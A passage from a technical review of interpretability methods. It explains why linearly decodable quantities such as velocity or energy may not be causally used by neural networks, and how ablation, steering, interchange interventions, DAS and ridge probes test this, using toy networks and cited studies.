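h′ = h − (u·h)u

Ablating the probe's direction makes the probe output its constant b for every input. If b is 0, the decoded velocity is 0, and a network that uses velocity should predict that the ball stays where it is. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ablated a probe's direction in a language model, which changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements, compared with 0.7% for random sparse-autoencoder features. So the model depends on something along that direction, but ablation alone can't show that it is the quantity the probe predicts.

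Steering adds a chosen amount α of the direction u to the activation h, giving h′ = h + αu. The shortest edit that raises the probe's reading by Δv is Δv·w/(w·w), where w is the probe's weight vector.

For an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, then gives the base activation the source's value along u:

h′ = h_base + (u·h_source − u·h_base)u

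The new value along u is one the network produces on the source input, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose how far to move the activation. Everything at right angles to u keeps its base value. Replacing the whole activation would be easier, but if the later layers receive nothing else from the base input, the output would always be the source's output, whether or not the network used velocity.

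### How far the output should move

An edit that changes the output may only have disturbed something the network uses. The stronger test is whether the output changes by the amount the derivative's role predicts (for the ball's next position, Δv times the time step) while everything else stays the same.

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turned a similar standard into two scores for facts in language models. The researchers swap part of the activation for Tokyo into a prompt about Paris. If that part holds the continent, the model should now place Paris in Asia but still answer that people there speak French. The Cause score is how often the intended answer changes, and the Iso score is how often unrelated answers stay the same. Swapping the whole activation averaged only 40.5% over the two scores on new entities. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that includes the same task, also found that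 whole-activation swaps failed to isolate a city's country.

For velocity, the two scores measure how far the predicted next position moves compared with the correct amount, and how much the edit changes outputs that shouldn't depend on velocity, such as the ball's current position or the motion of another ball. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) uses a demanding version of this test. It edits an object's velocity once in a network that simulates two objects, then runs the network for 12 more steps without new observations. The resulting trajectory must match a simulator's trajectory for the new velocity, preserve what the edit shouldn't affect, and stay physically valid.

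### Three small networks

The most common mistake is easy to see in networks with two hidden units. Suppose a ball's last two positions are x_t = 5 and x_{t−1} = 3, and the time step is 1, so the velocity is 2. Network A stores both positions and outputs x_t. Network B also stores both positions, but outputs 2x_t − x_{t−1}, which is the ball's next position if its velocity is constant. Network C stores x_t and the difference x_t − x_{t−1}, and outputs the sum of these two stored values.

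A linear probe recovers velocity from each network with an R² of 1. We raise the velocity to 4. If the ball's position is still 5, A's output should stay at 5, and the other two networks should predict 9.

| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer | (5, 3) | (5, 3) | (5, 2) |
| Output before the edit | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Velocity probe's weights | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 0, 1 |
| Edit along the probe's direction | (6, 2) | (6, 2) | (5, 4) |
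| Output after that edit | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| Edit that holds position fixed | (5, 1) | (5, 1) | (5, 4) |
| Output after that edit | 5 | 9 | 9 |

In A and B, the edit along the probe's direction raises the velocity by the intended 2, by moving the latest position forward by 1 and the previous one back by 1. A's output depends only on position, so it rises from 5 to 6, which looks like evidence that A uses velocity. B does use velocity, but its output overshoots to 10. Lowering only the previous position, to 1, gives the right answer in both networks.

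Ablation has the same problem. Removing the probe's direction from (5, 3) leaves (4, 4), which sets the velocity to 0 but also changes the position to 4. A's output falls from 5 to 4, even though A doesn't use the velocity.

Networks B and C compute the same thing in different coordinates. If B's layer holds (h₁, h₂), C's layer holds (h₁, h₁ − h₂). In C's coordinates, the faulty edit to B moves the layer from (5, 2) to (6, 4), which raises the position by 1 as well as the velocity by 2. So whether it is safe to edit along the probe's direction depends on which coordinates the network stores, and that can't be determined from R².

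Repeating the test on more inputs doesn't expose the error in A. *The Objective Decides* scores interchange interventions by the correlation between the change in output and the difference in the probed quantity between source and base. The correlation doesn't depend on units, which helps when comparing different systems. But for every pair of inputs, interchanging A's probe direction moves the output by exactly half the difference in velocity, so the correlation is 1. The slope is more informative. It is 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B along the probe's direction, whereas edits that hold position fixed give the correct slopes of 0 and 1.

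*The Objective Decides* warns that an interchange can move the output for purely algebraic reasons if the probed quantity is close to a linear function of the network's outputs, as velocity often is. For momentum, which is also linear, the paper reports a correlation of −0.71 with the next-state output and treats the result as confounded.

### Holding the right things fixed

In a larger layer, we can fit a probe w for velocity and another, q, for position. An edit δ then has to satisfy two conditions: w·δ = Δv, so that the velocity reading changes by the right amount, and q·δ = 0, so that the position reading doesn't change. One way to meet both is to remove from w the part that lies along q:

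w⊥ = w − ((w·q)/(q·q))q

δ = Δv·w⊥/(w·w⊥)

In network B, w = (1, −1) and q = (1, 0), so w⊥ = (0, −1). For Δv = 2, this gives δ = (0, −2), the edit that worked.

Acceleration needs more care, because its probe overlaps with both position and velocity. With three stored positions and a time step of 1, the probe's weights are 1, −2 and 1. Raising acceleration by 2 along the probe's direction also raises the latest position by 1/3 and the latest difference by 1. A network that extrapolates at constant velocity would therefore change its prediction by 4/3, even though it ignores acceleration. Changing only the oldest position leaves the latest position and difference fixed, so this network's prediction stays the same.

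The researcher also has to specify which velocity stays fixed when the acceleration changes. Suppose the acceleration rises by 2. If the researcher changes only the oldest position, the difference between the two latest positions stays fixed, and a network that extrapolates with constant acceleration should move its prediction by 2. But that difference is the velocity half a step ago. To hold the present velocity fixed instead, the researcher must raise the middle position by 1 and the oldest by 4, and the prediction should move by only 1. Both tests are legitimate, but their correct answers differ, so the researcher should work out the answer before running the network.

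Sometimes a fixed direction isn't enough, because the right edit depends on where the object is and how fast it is moving. The network in *Compact but Moving* (2026) stores the state of two objects in 192 numbers. To change a velocity, a frozen formula uses the requested change and the objects' current positions and velocities to calculate how far to move along four directions.

### Reading directions and writing directions

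The mistake with network A is an old one in brain imaging. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes filters from activation patterns. A filter is the list of weights that extracts a signal from many measurements. An activation pattern is how the measurements change when the signal changes. In this section's terms, a filter is a direction for reading a quantity, and a pattern is a direction for writing it.

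In one of their examples, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best filter subtracts the second sensor from the first, with weights of 1 and −1. The second sensor records none of the brain signal, but it gets as much weight as the first because subtracting it cancels the heartbeat. The activation pattern is (1, 0), because a stronger brain signal changes only the first sensor's reading.

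The velocity probe on network B has the same weights, and here they cancel the latest position. The first unit holds the position and the second holds the position minus the velocity. If velocity rises by 1 while the position stays fixed, only the second unit changes, and it falls by 1. The pattern is therefore (0, −1), the direction that gave the right answers.

Haufe and colleagues prove that a set of filters determines a unique set of patterns:

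A = Σ_h W Σ_r⁻¹

The columns of W are the probes' weight vectors, and the columns of A are the patterns. Σ_h is the covariance matrix of the activations, and Σ_r is the covariance matrix of the probes' readings. A least-squares regression from the readings to the activations gives the same patterns, so A is a reverse probe for several quantities at once. For position and velocity in network B, the patterns are (1, 1) and (0, −1). Adding (1, 1) shifts the whole trajectory without changing the speed.

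Including position in this calculation matters because the pattern for velocity alone, which is the covariance of each unit with the velocity reading, holds position fixed only if position and velocity are uncorrelated in the data. They are uncorrelated in the sine waves with random phases. But suppose the balls set off ten time steps ago from positions unrelated to their speeds. Faster balls are now further along, and the pattern for velocity alone is (10, 9). Using it to raise the velocity from 2 to 4 changes (5, 3) to (25, 21), which gives the ball the right speed but also moves it 20 metres.

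An interchange can use separate directions for reading and writing:

h′ = h_base + (w·h_source − w·h_base)a

where w is the velocity probe and a is the velocity pattern from the joint calculation. Suppose the source ball has positions 10 and 6, so its velocity is 4. The velocity readings are 4 and 2, and the edit changes (5, 3) to (5, 1), as it should. An ordinary interchange along the pattern would fail, because it would copy the source's previous position, 6, and give a velocity of −1.

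Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the gap between reading and writing in three language models. They started from the mean difference, which is the average activation for true answers minus the average for false ones, or the same for positive and negative reviews. When there are two classes, this is the pattern for the class. They then built a series of directions running from the best separator of the two classes to the mean difference:

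w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here Δμ is the mean difference and Σ_W is the covariance within each class. A small λ gives a direction that cancels noise, and a very large λ gives the mean difference.

Stronger edits usually have larger effects, so Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the strength of the edit along each direction until all the edits disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. The best probe had only 21–64% of the mean difference's effect for truthfulness, but about the same effect for sentiment.

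### Training a direction on interventions

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a direction by testing interventions instead of fitting a probe. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced it. For a moving ball, it works like this:

1. Write the hypothesis as a simple program, such as "add the velocity to the position". For each base and source, the program gives the output to expect after an interchange, which is the base's position plus the source's velocity.
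2. Rotate the base and source activations with the same matrix, replace one or more of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's, and rotate back.
3. Run the later layers and compare the output with the program's answer.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to shrink the error, without changing the network's weights.

The researcher then scores the rotation on new pairs. When outputs are categories, the score is the share of interventions that give the predicted output. Squared error is more natural when the network outputs a position.

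Geiger and colleagues show why the rotation helps, using a network that receives two numbers, each 0 or 1, and answers yes only if both are 1. The hidden layer is the input rotated by 20 degrees, and the answer is yes if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is positive. The layer holds (−0.34, 0.94) for the input (0, 1) and (0.60, 1.28) for (1, 1). Copying h₁ from the second run to the first should change the answer to yes, but the expression equals −0.26, so the answer is still no. If the rotation is undone before copying the first coordinate and redone afterwards, the expression equals 0.08 and the answer is correctly yes.

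However, a rotation preserves right angles, so when DAS swaps a single coordinate, it reads and writes along the same direction. In network B, no single direction works for both reading and writing velocity. To read x_t − x_{t−1}, the swap must use the direction (1, −1), but writing along that direction overshoots by half. DAS would therefore succeed on C and fail on B, although the two networks differ only in their coordinates. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS with a learned invertible function in place of the rotation. An invertible linear map would be enough for B, because it could turn B's coordinates into C's.

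DAS also needs its own baselines, because it searches for interventions that work. Geiger and colleagues tried it on untrained networks that received 16 numbers as input and performed no better than chance on the task. In small networks DAS found no intervention that worked, but when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input, interchange accuracy rose well above chance.

A successful search may also find only the inputs needed to compute a quantity, not the quantity itself. In a BERT model, Geiger and colleagues found a set of directions that seemed to hold the relation between two words, such as that a dog is a mammal. A second search within those directions found one of the words itself, with an interchange accuracy of about 0.97. The layer was storing both words, so it may not have computed the relation yet. In a different network, trained to compare pairs of objects,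 the same check gave about 0.5, no better than chance. The equivalent check for velocity is to search within the velocity directions for a single position.

Standard DAS rewards the intended change but doesn't penalise other changes. Huang and colleagues added training examples in which the output should not change, which raised the average of the Cause and Iso scores from 56.5% to 60.1% on new entities and from 57.3% to 65.6% on new prompts. Some pairs of attributes, such as latitude and longitude, remained hard to separate with every supervised method they tried. Position and velocity may be just as hard to separate in some networks, so failing to isolate velocity doesn't show that the network ignores it.

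### Why ordinary regression can find a direction that does nothing

A probe's direction can also fail, independently of position, because ordinary least-squares regression may put most of its weight on parts of the activation that the network doesn't use, as *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows.

They describe the activations by their principal components, which are uncorrelated, so the regression sets the weight on each one separately:

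weight = cov/(σ² + λ/n)

Here cov is the component's covariance with the target in the sample, σ² is the component's variance, n is the number of examples and λ is the ridge penalty. With λ = 0, this is ordinary regression. Even a component unrelated to the target has some chance covariance with it, typically about σσ_f/√n, where σ_f is the target's standard deviation. Ordinary regression divides that by σ², so the component gets a chance weight of about σ_f/(σ√n), which is larger for components that vary less.

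Suppose the target has a standard deviation of 1 and there are 10,000 examples. The network uses a component that has variance 1 and covariance 0.9 with the target, so the probe gives it a weight of 0.9. An irrelevant component has a standard deviation of only 0.001. Its chance covariance with the target is about 0.00001, so its weight is about 10. It adds only about 0.0001 to R², but the probe points almost entirely along it. The shortest edit that raises the probe's reading by 1 therefore moves the useful component by only 0.009, and the output hardly changes. With ridge regularization at λ/n = 0.01, the weights become 0.89 and 0.001, and the probe points along the useful component.

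Emneby and colleagues tested this in two networks. One was a four-layer transformer that predicts symbols from a simple random process with three hidden states. The best possible predictor tracks the probability of each state, and those probabilities determine the correct prediction exactly. They fitted probes for the three probabilities on every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, steered the network towards new probabilities, and compared its predictions with the correct ones.

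The other network was the language model Llama-2-7B. They gave it 8,000 prompts stating that a named person "was born in 19", and probed layer 8 for the birth year. They then replaced one person's value along the probe's direction with another person's, and checked whether the model's predicted decade changed to the other person's decade. In both networks they compared ordinary regression, the ridge probe whose penalty gave the best intervention results, and DAS.

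| Network | Method | Probe error | Error after intervention | Variance along the direction | Angle from DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-state process | Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ordinary regression | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
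| | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

(All errors are mean squared errors. For the three-state process, the variance and angle describe the plane that each method found.)

In both networks, ordinary regression gave the best probe but almost useless interventions. The 13.7 for Llama is the error with no intervention. The birth years have a variance of 1 after rescaling, so the probe errors correspond to R² values of about 0.93 for ordinary regression, 0.75 for ridge and 0.31 for DAS. Ranking these directions by R² therefore reverses their ranking by intervention error.

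Two random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama's activations are nearly always within 3° of a right angle, so an angle of 26.3° between a ridge probe's direction and the one DAS found is close agreement. This is striking because DAS uses a different method, and the ridge probes used intervention results only to choose the penalty.

Testing the probe on held-out data reveals the problem in only one of the networks. On new names, ordinary regression's error rose to 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ridge. On held-out sequences from the three-state process, ordinary regression still had about a tenth of ridge's error, and its direction still had no effect. Chance can't explain the weights that the main probe put on useless components for that process, because the data included every sequence. Emneby and colleagues leave open where those covariances come from.

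They also tested whether many components that have no effect alone might affect the output together. They ran DAS on combinations of the 100 components with the most weight in Llama's ordinary regression probe and found no direction that affected the output. This makes a joint effect less likely but doesn't rule it out, because those components held only 34.8% of the squared weight.

The evidence for ridge is much stronger in the small transformer, where it cut the intervention error by about 99%. In Llama it only halved the error, and the typical error was still about 2.7 decades, though DAS did hardly better. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty on the same data they used to report the results, but they chose among only about a dozen penalties, so this probably had little effect on such large gaps. They recommend choosing the penalty by its intervention results, and note that their theory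 explains why ordinary regression can fail but doesn't show that ridge will find what the network uses.

A larger ridge penalty isn't always better. As the penalty grows, the probe's weights become proportional to each component's covariance with the target, which is Haufe and colleagues' pattern for a single quantity. In Llama, interventions got worse beyond the best penalty. Chance may be part of the reason, since the covariance a component has with the target by chance grows with the component's standard deviation. Llama's largest component has a variance of 25,570, so with 8,000 prompts its covariance with birth year could easily be 1.8 by chance. A component with a variance of 3.8, the same as the ridge direction's, can't have a covariance above 2 even if it correlated perfectly with birth year.

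A large penalty causes another problem for derivatives, because velocity often lies along a direction with little variance. In the noise-free sine wave with samples 0.1 seconds apart, the variance is 0.0025 along (1, −1) and 0.9975 along (1, 1). A penalty of λ/n = 0.0025 hardly affects a probe for position, but it halves the velocity probe's weight on (1, −1) and cuts its R² from 1 to 0.75. Ridge also isn't designed to hold position fixed, so it doesn't replace the correction for networks like A and B.

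### Controls and an order of work

*The Objective Decides* repeats every interchange with a random direction and with a probe refitted on shuffled labels, and accepts a result only if both controls have almost no effect. The first control measures how much any edit would disturb the output, and the second tests whether the fitting procedure alone tends to find influential directions.

Neither control replaces holding position fixed. In network A, if position and velocity are uncorrelated, no direction gives a higher interchange slope than the probe's 0.5, so the probe's direction would beat every random one. Shuffled labels can also mislead in very small layers. For the sine wave above, ordinary regression on shuffled velocities in A or B usually gives a direction within a few degrees of the real probe's, because both regressions favour the direction with the least variance. The control then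 fails in both networks, even though B uses velocity.

For a derivative, a reasonable order of work is:

1. Write down how far each output should move for a given change in the derivative, and which quantities must stay fixed. For velocity, include the current position. For acceleration, include position and velocity.
2. Fit ridge probes for the derivative and for each of the fixed quantities, over a range of penalties, on one set of trajectories.
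3. Calculate the patterns for all these quantities together. Check that adding the derivative's pattern changes the derivative's reading by 1 and the other readings by 0.
4. On a second set of trajectories, interchange the derivative between pairs of inputs, reading with the probe and writing with the pattern. Use these results to choose the layer and penalty.
5. On a third set, plot the actual change in output against the predicted change. The slope should be close to 1, with little scatter. Report the slope as well as the correlation, along with any change in outputs that should have stayed the same.
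6. Repeat the third-set test with at least a hundred random directions. Remove from each one the part that would change the position reading, and make the edits as large as the real ones.
7. Refit the probes on shuffled derivative labels, swapping whole trajectories, and run the same search for the best layer and penalty. If these edits also produce a slope near 1, the test can't distinguish the derivative from whatever the fitting procedure favours.
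8. If the real edits have little effect, run DAS on the same pairs, with an invertible linear map as well as a rotation, and again on an untrained network. If DAS finds a direction that works on new pairs in the trained network only, the fault was in the probe's direction.

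## What intervention studies found, and how interventions mislead

Few researchers have intervened on physical quantities inside networks. *The Objective Decides* is one of the closest tests to the ball researcher's problem. Its pendulum network encoded energy with an R² of 1.00 but did not use it to predict the next state.

### Energy in a pendulum network and a fluid simulator

The paper calls its score, the correlation from the previous section between the change in output and the difference in the probed quantity, the transfer correlation. It was near zero for next-state prediction in several systems, but positive for a second output fitted to the same frozen activations (for the pendulum, the one that reports how far it swings):

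| System | Quantity | Probe R² | Next-state output | Output fitted to the quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | +0.97 |
| Electrical circuit | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Particle under a central force | Angular momentum | 0.99 | +0.02 | +1.00 |
| Orbiting body | Energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | +0.39 |
| Poseidon-B (fluid flow) | Kinetic energy | 0.92 | +0.06 | +0.85 |

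Poseidon-B is a pretrained network with 158 million parameters that predicts fluid flows and other systems governed by partial differential equations. Because the researchers didn't train it, the result from Poseidon-B is the hardest to dismiss as a product of their own small networks.

The paper also lists the vibrating string, with an R² of 0.99 for energy, but that score comes from a network trained to output energy. The next-state network scored only 0.13, so the string isn't an example of a quantity that is easy to decode but unused.

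We should expect the near-zero correlations in the next-state column, because the pendulum network receives the angle and the angular velocity, which together determine the next state, so that state can be predicted without the energy. The paper calls this the worst case for finding that a network uses a conserved quantity. A network that receives only a ball's positions is different, because the next position depends on the velocity, which is not among its inputs.

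### Was the positive result guaranteed?

The second output is suspect because, according to the paper's appendix, it comes from a small network trained to predict the probed quantity from the frozen activations, with an R² of at least 0.99.

Suppose this output were linear and learned the same weights as the probe, so it returned w·h + b. An interchange along w replaces w·h with its value from the source, so the output would change by the difference between the two probe readings. For a least-squares probe, the transfer correlation would then be √R² and the slope would be R², whatever the rest of the network did. With an R² of 1.00, both would be 1.

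The actual outputs weren't exact copies of the probes. The circuit scored 0.31, whereas a copy would have scored about 0.995, and the slope in Poseidon-B was 0.62, whereas a copy would have given 0.92. Still, a clearly positive correlation was likely from the start.

The paper responds to a related worry, that the two results merely describe one representation in two ways. The activations, the probe and the edit are identical in both tests, it argues, so the difference can't lie in the representation. That is correct, and the addition networks with different output weights showed the same thing. But only the new output was trained to report energy, so its result still doesn't show that the original network would use energy if its task required it. The string is better evidence that the training objective matters, because there the whole network was trained on energy and became much easier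 to decode.

The size of the positive effect is uncertain too. A more conservative estimator gives +0.17 for the pendulum (95% interval 0.06 to 0.28). The negative half of the result is better supported, because it doesn't depend on the second output and it held in two layers and for edits of 1, 5 and 16 dimensions.

### A rule about linear outputs

The paper warns about quantities that are close to linear functions of the output, such as momentum and often velocity. Under a broader rule that includes this warning, interchanging a nonlinear quantity with no linear trend over the data, such as energy, should leave the next-state prediction unchanged.

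The paper's decisive test used the momentum of two bodies joined by a spring, which had a strongly negative transfer correlation. (The paper gives it as −1.02, which is impossible for a correlation, and elsewhere as −0.69.) When the next-state output was replaced with one trained to report asinh(momentum), a nonlinear function, the correlation became +0.60. The paper attributes this change to the output's new algebra. But it also reports +1.00 for an output fitted to momentum itself, so training the output to report momentum is enough to explain the change of sign.

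The rule also depends on where the researcher makes the edit. In Poseidon-B, the total horizontal velocity of the fluid is a linear function of the output. Interchanging this quantity in a layer near the output moved the prediction with a slope of 0.158, compared with 0.022 for a random direction. In the network's narrowest layer, far from the output, the slope was −0.0007, although the probe's R² was 0.998.

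### Does the test predict failures on new data?

*The Objective Decides* also claims that its intervention score predicts which networks will fail outside their training distribution. It tested twelve networks trained on a task with a shortcut, a feature that gives the right answer on the training data but not on the shifted data. Probes for the correct feature had an R² of 1.00 in all twelve. The paper subtracted the next-state correlation from the correlation for the fitted output. This difference averaged −0.13 in six networks, which were right 14% of the time on the shifted data, and +0.66 in the other six, which were always right.

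Across the twelve networks, the difference had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy on the shifted data. But the networks fall into two groups, and any measure that clearly separates the groups would have a correlation close to 1. The result is good evidence that R² can miss a serious failure, but much weaker evidence that the intervention score could rank networks that differ less sharply.

### The same gap in language and vision

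Language researchers had already distinguished what a probe can decode from what a model uses. In 2021, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe finds and measures how the model's behaviour changes. According to *Decodability is Not Causality*, they found that a property's probing score need not correlate with its importance for the task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, also from 2021, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy changed the task instead, training models on sentence comparisons that didn't require a particular linguistic property. Probes could still recover the property. In their synthetic tasks, probes could recover even properties that varied at random.

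Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches between causality and decodability in both directions within one network. They fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes on an empty grid, which it learned to do perfectly. The network has a separate activation for each image patch and one for the CLS token, from which it produces its answer. They took an image with two objects, A and B, removed B to make a second image, and copied activations from the network's run on one image to its run on the other.

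| Activation | Layers | Probe for the count | Effect of copying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch containing an object | Middle | Weak | Changes the answer |
| Patch containing an object | Final | Over 90% accurate | None |
| CLS token | Middle | About 90% accurate | None |
| CLS token | Final | Not the limiting factor | Changes the answer |

The most surprising result is for object patches in the middle layers, because it holds even for object A, which appears in both images. Copying A's activation from the two-object image into the one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. The activation must have carried information about the rest of the image, even though a probe could recover little of the count from it. The effect was only partial with larger counts. In one case, copying a rectangle's activation from an image of three objects into an image of the rectangle alone raised the answer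 to 2, but never to 3.

Huang and Chang saw the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images, all with one trained network. The low probe scores in the middle layers may be partly due to a lack of data, since the training split had 750 images and each activation has 768 numbers. Copying a whole activation transfers everything in it, so the changed answers show that these patches matter, but not that the network reads a count from them.

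Steering a language model can also work when a decoder can't find the answer in its activations. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, took the average difference between activations with and without worked examples of a task, and added it to the activations for new prompts. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, this improved performance enough to count as successful steering, although applying the model's own output weights to its unedited activations didn't reveal the answer at any layer. In only 3 combinations was the answer decodable but steering unsuccessful. A nonlinear probe found the answer in 5 of the 10, so half of those mismatches were due to the simple decoder. The other 5 may have occurred because the added direction carries an instruction to do the task, rather than the answer.

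### Brackets, and an edit that may have come too late

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on balanced sequences such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, the network has to find the most recent one that is still open. Linear probes also recovered depth, the number of brackets currently open, with an R² between 0.71 and 0.89 on the harder versions of the task.

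Removing the depth direction from the activations did not reduce accuracy on those versions. Blocking the attention from each closing position to the matching open bracket lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a random connection. So the network needs that connection to choose the right closing bracket, and doesn't seem to need the depth direction at the point where it was removed.

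An appendix makes the result less clear-cut. Removing the probes' directions from the vectors that determine attention reduced the attention on the correct bracket by 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 would be all of it. The probes read the output of the last layer, after attention has been computed. If Sharma and colleagues removed the directions there in the earlier test, the edit came too late to affect attention. But they report no comparison with random directions for the attention test, so the drop may not be specific to depth or distance.

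Their accuracy measure could also miss a use of depth. It covers bracket pairs at least ten positions apart, and mainly tests whether the network picks the right type of bracket. But depth could also help the network decide when to close a bracket, because the sequences have a maximum depth, at which the next symbol must be a closing bracket.

A direction can affect behaviour even if most of its parts don't. *Decodability is Not Causality* split its truth probe for the language model Gemma-2-9B into sparse-autoencoder features. Removing 16 features that ranked highly for both the probe and the model's output changed 13% of answers. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. On held-out statements, the first two figures were closer, at 12.2% and 8.5%.

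### Variables that networks do use

Some decoded variables do pass the test. The best-known example is the Othello board in *Emergent World Representations* (2023), by Li, Hopkins and colleagues, who trained a transformer on sequences of legal moves without showing it a board. Probes recovered the contents of the squares, and when the researchers edited the activations to flip a disc, the predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. Legal moves depend on the board, so predicting them required this variable, whereas the pendulum network's task could be done without computing energy.

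In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) ran an intervention with clear controls. They found directions for facts such as "Paris is part of France". To edit this fact, they subtracted the direction for France from the activations for Paris, added the one for Germany, and checked whether the model now assigned Germany a higher probability than France. They tested on held-out parts of each hierarchy, such as Asia and Africa for places.

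In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the right category 75% of the time, and the edits succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 0.14% for random edits of the same size. This criterion is lenient because Germany only has to rank above France. The intended answer ranked first among all the options after 31% of edits, up from 1% before. Results varied between models. In Qwen3 14B, decoding accuracy was between 58% and 90% depending on the subject, but edits succeeded only 12% to 55% of the time.

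### Edits that miss a quantity the network uses

A failed edit is often weaker evidence than it looks, partly because a network may store the same quantity several times. Suppose a layer holds a ball's position and three identical copies of its velocity, and the output adds the position to the average of the copies. Editing one copy moves the output by only a third of the correct amount. If the output used the median instead, editing one copy wouldn't change the output. Ridge regression spreads its weight evenly over identical copies, so an edit along its direction would change all three, but it would miss copies in other layers or at other positions in the sequence.

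*The Objective Decides* suggests that such redundancy makes its positive correlations too low. For an output trained to give a pendulum's energy, widening the hidden layer from 16 to 32 and then 64 units left the probe's R² at 0.98, but the transfer correlation fell from 0.70 to 0.37 and then 0.19. Extra copies would explain the drop, but so would the problem Emneby and colleagues found, in which a regression puts much of its weight on components the network doesn't use.

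The researcher can look for other copies of the derivative by removing the probe's direction, fitting a new probe to what remains, and repeating until the probe fails. Editing all the directions together then tests them as a group. The researcher must compare the result with the same edit to random subspaces of the same size, because removing many directions can damage any network.

Networks can also compensate for an edit. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point to earlier work on large language models in which normally inactive backup parts took over when researchers removed a component. Here is a small example. Two units, v₁ and v₂, both hold the velocity of a ball at position x, and the output is

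x + v₁ + max(0, v₂ − v₁)

The last term is the backup. For a ball at position 5 with velocity 2, the backup equals 0 and the output is 7. If we set v₁ to 0, the backup rises to 2 and the output is still 7, so ablation makes v₁ look useless. If we raise v₁ to 4, the backup stays at 0 and the output rises to 9, as it should. If we ablate v₁ but hold the backup at 0, the output falls to 5, which shows that it depends on v₁.

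*The Objective Decides* reports that the rest of the network cancelled between 76% and 99.9% of an edit's effect within one step. This could be self-repair, but the result might look the same if later layers didn't use most of what the edit changed. Freezing the later parts would help tell these explanations apart.

A network may also not represent a quantity along a single direction, in which case editing along the probe's direction can fail even though the network uses the quantity. Suppose one unit holds ReLU(v) and another holds ReLU(−v), so that a velocity of 2 appears as (2, 0), and the network adds the two units to get the ball's speed. The velocity probe has weights 1 and −1. The smallest edit that raises its reading to 4 gives (3, −1), which leaves the speed at 2, whereas a ball with a velocity of 4 would give (4, 0) and a speed of 4. Copying both units from a run with that velocity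 does produce a speed of 4, so the researcher should try swapping activations in planes or larger subspaces before concluding that the network ignores velocity.

An intervention can also fail because of the layer at which it is made. In the counting network, copying the CLS token had no effect in the middle layers, perhaps because attention was still adding information to it. Copying object patches had no effect in the final layers, perhaps because attention had finished reading from them. Repeating the edit at every layer, and at several layers at once, would catch both cases.

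Finally, the network may use the quantity for an output the researcher doesn't measure. If a network predicts whether a ball is now left or right of a line, changing its representation of the ball's velocity shouldn't change the answer. Researchers can work out which outputs would change if the ball's real velocity changed, and test those. If there are none, a null result doesn't show whether the network could use velocity elsewhere.

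### Edits that switch on something new

The opposite error is to find an effect that the network doesn't normally produce. An edit can create an activation that no real input would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* explains that this can be harmless, but is a problem when the edit activates a hidden pathway. This is a part of the network that is inactive on real inputs but affects the output once active. For example, if the balls in the training data never move faster than 5 metres per second, a unit that computes max(0, v − 10) always outputs 0. Steering the velocity to 12 activates the unit, and the researcher may mistake its effect for the network's normal use of velocity.

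A researcher with a simulator can check an edit directly. If the edit is supposed to give the ball at position 5 a velocity of 4, the researcher can simulate a ball with that position and velocity, then compare the network's activation and output for it with the edited ones. Checking the size of the edit isn't enough, since even a small edit can produce an unnatural combination.

Makelov and colleagues show how a learned direction can activate a pathway in this way. Their smallest network takes a number x and stores (x, 0, x) in three units, whose output weights are 0, 2 and 1. The output is x and comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect it but is always 0.

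Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Interchanging the third unit changes the output from 1 to 5, as expected. Interchanging along the direction (1, 1, 0) changes the hidden layer from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5. This interchange takes the difference between the inputs from the first unit and adds half of it to the second. Interchanging either of these two units alone would not change the output.

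Makelov and colleagues found what looks like the same effect in the language model GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of the names, where the correct answer is the other name. They looked for the part of the model that stores which name came first. In one MLP sublayer, changing the activation along a learned direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Replacing the sublayer's whole activation increased the preference by 8%.

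To check a direction, they remove the part that the next set of weights cancels and repeat the interchange with what remains. For the MLP direction, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. For a direction in the residual stream, the running total that passes between layers, it fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%, so they accept that direction as genuine.

### The dispute over illusions

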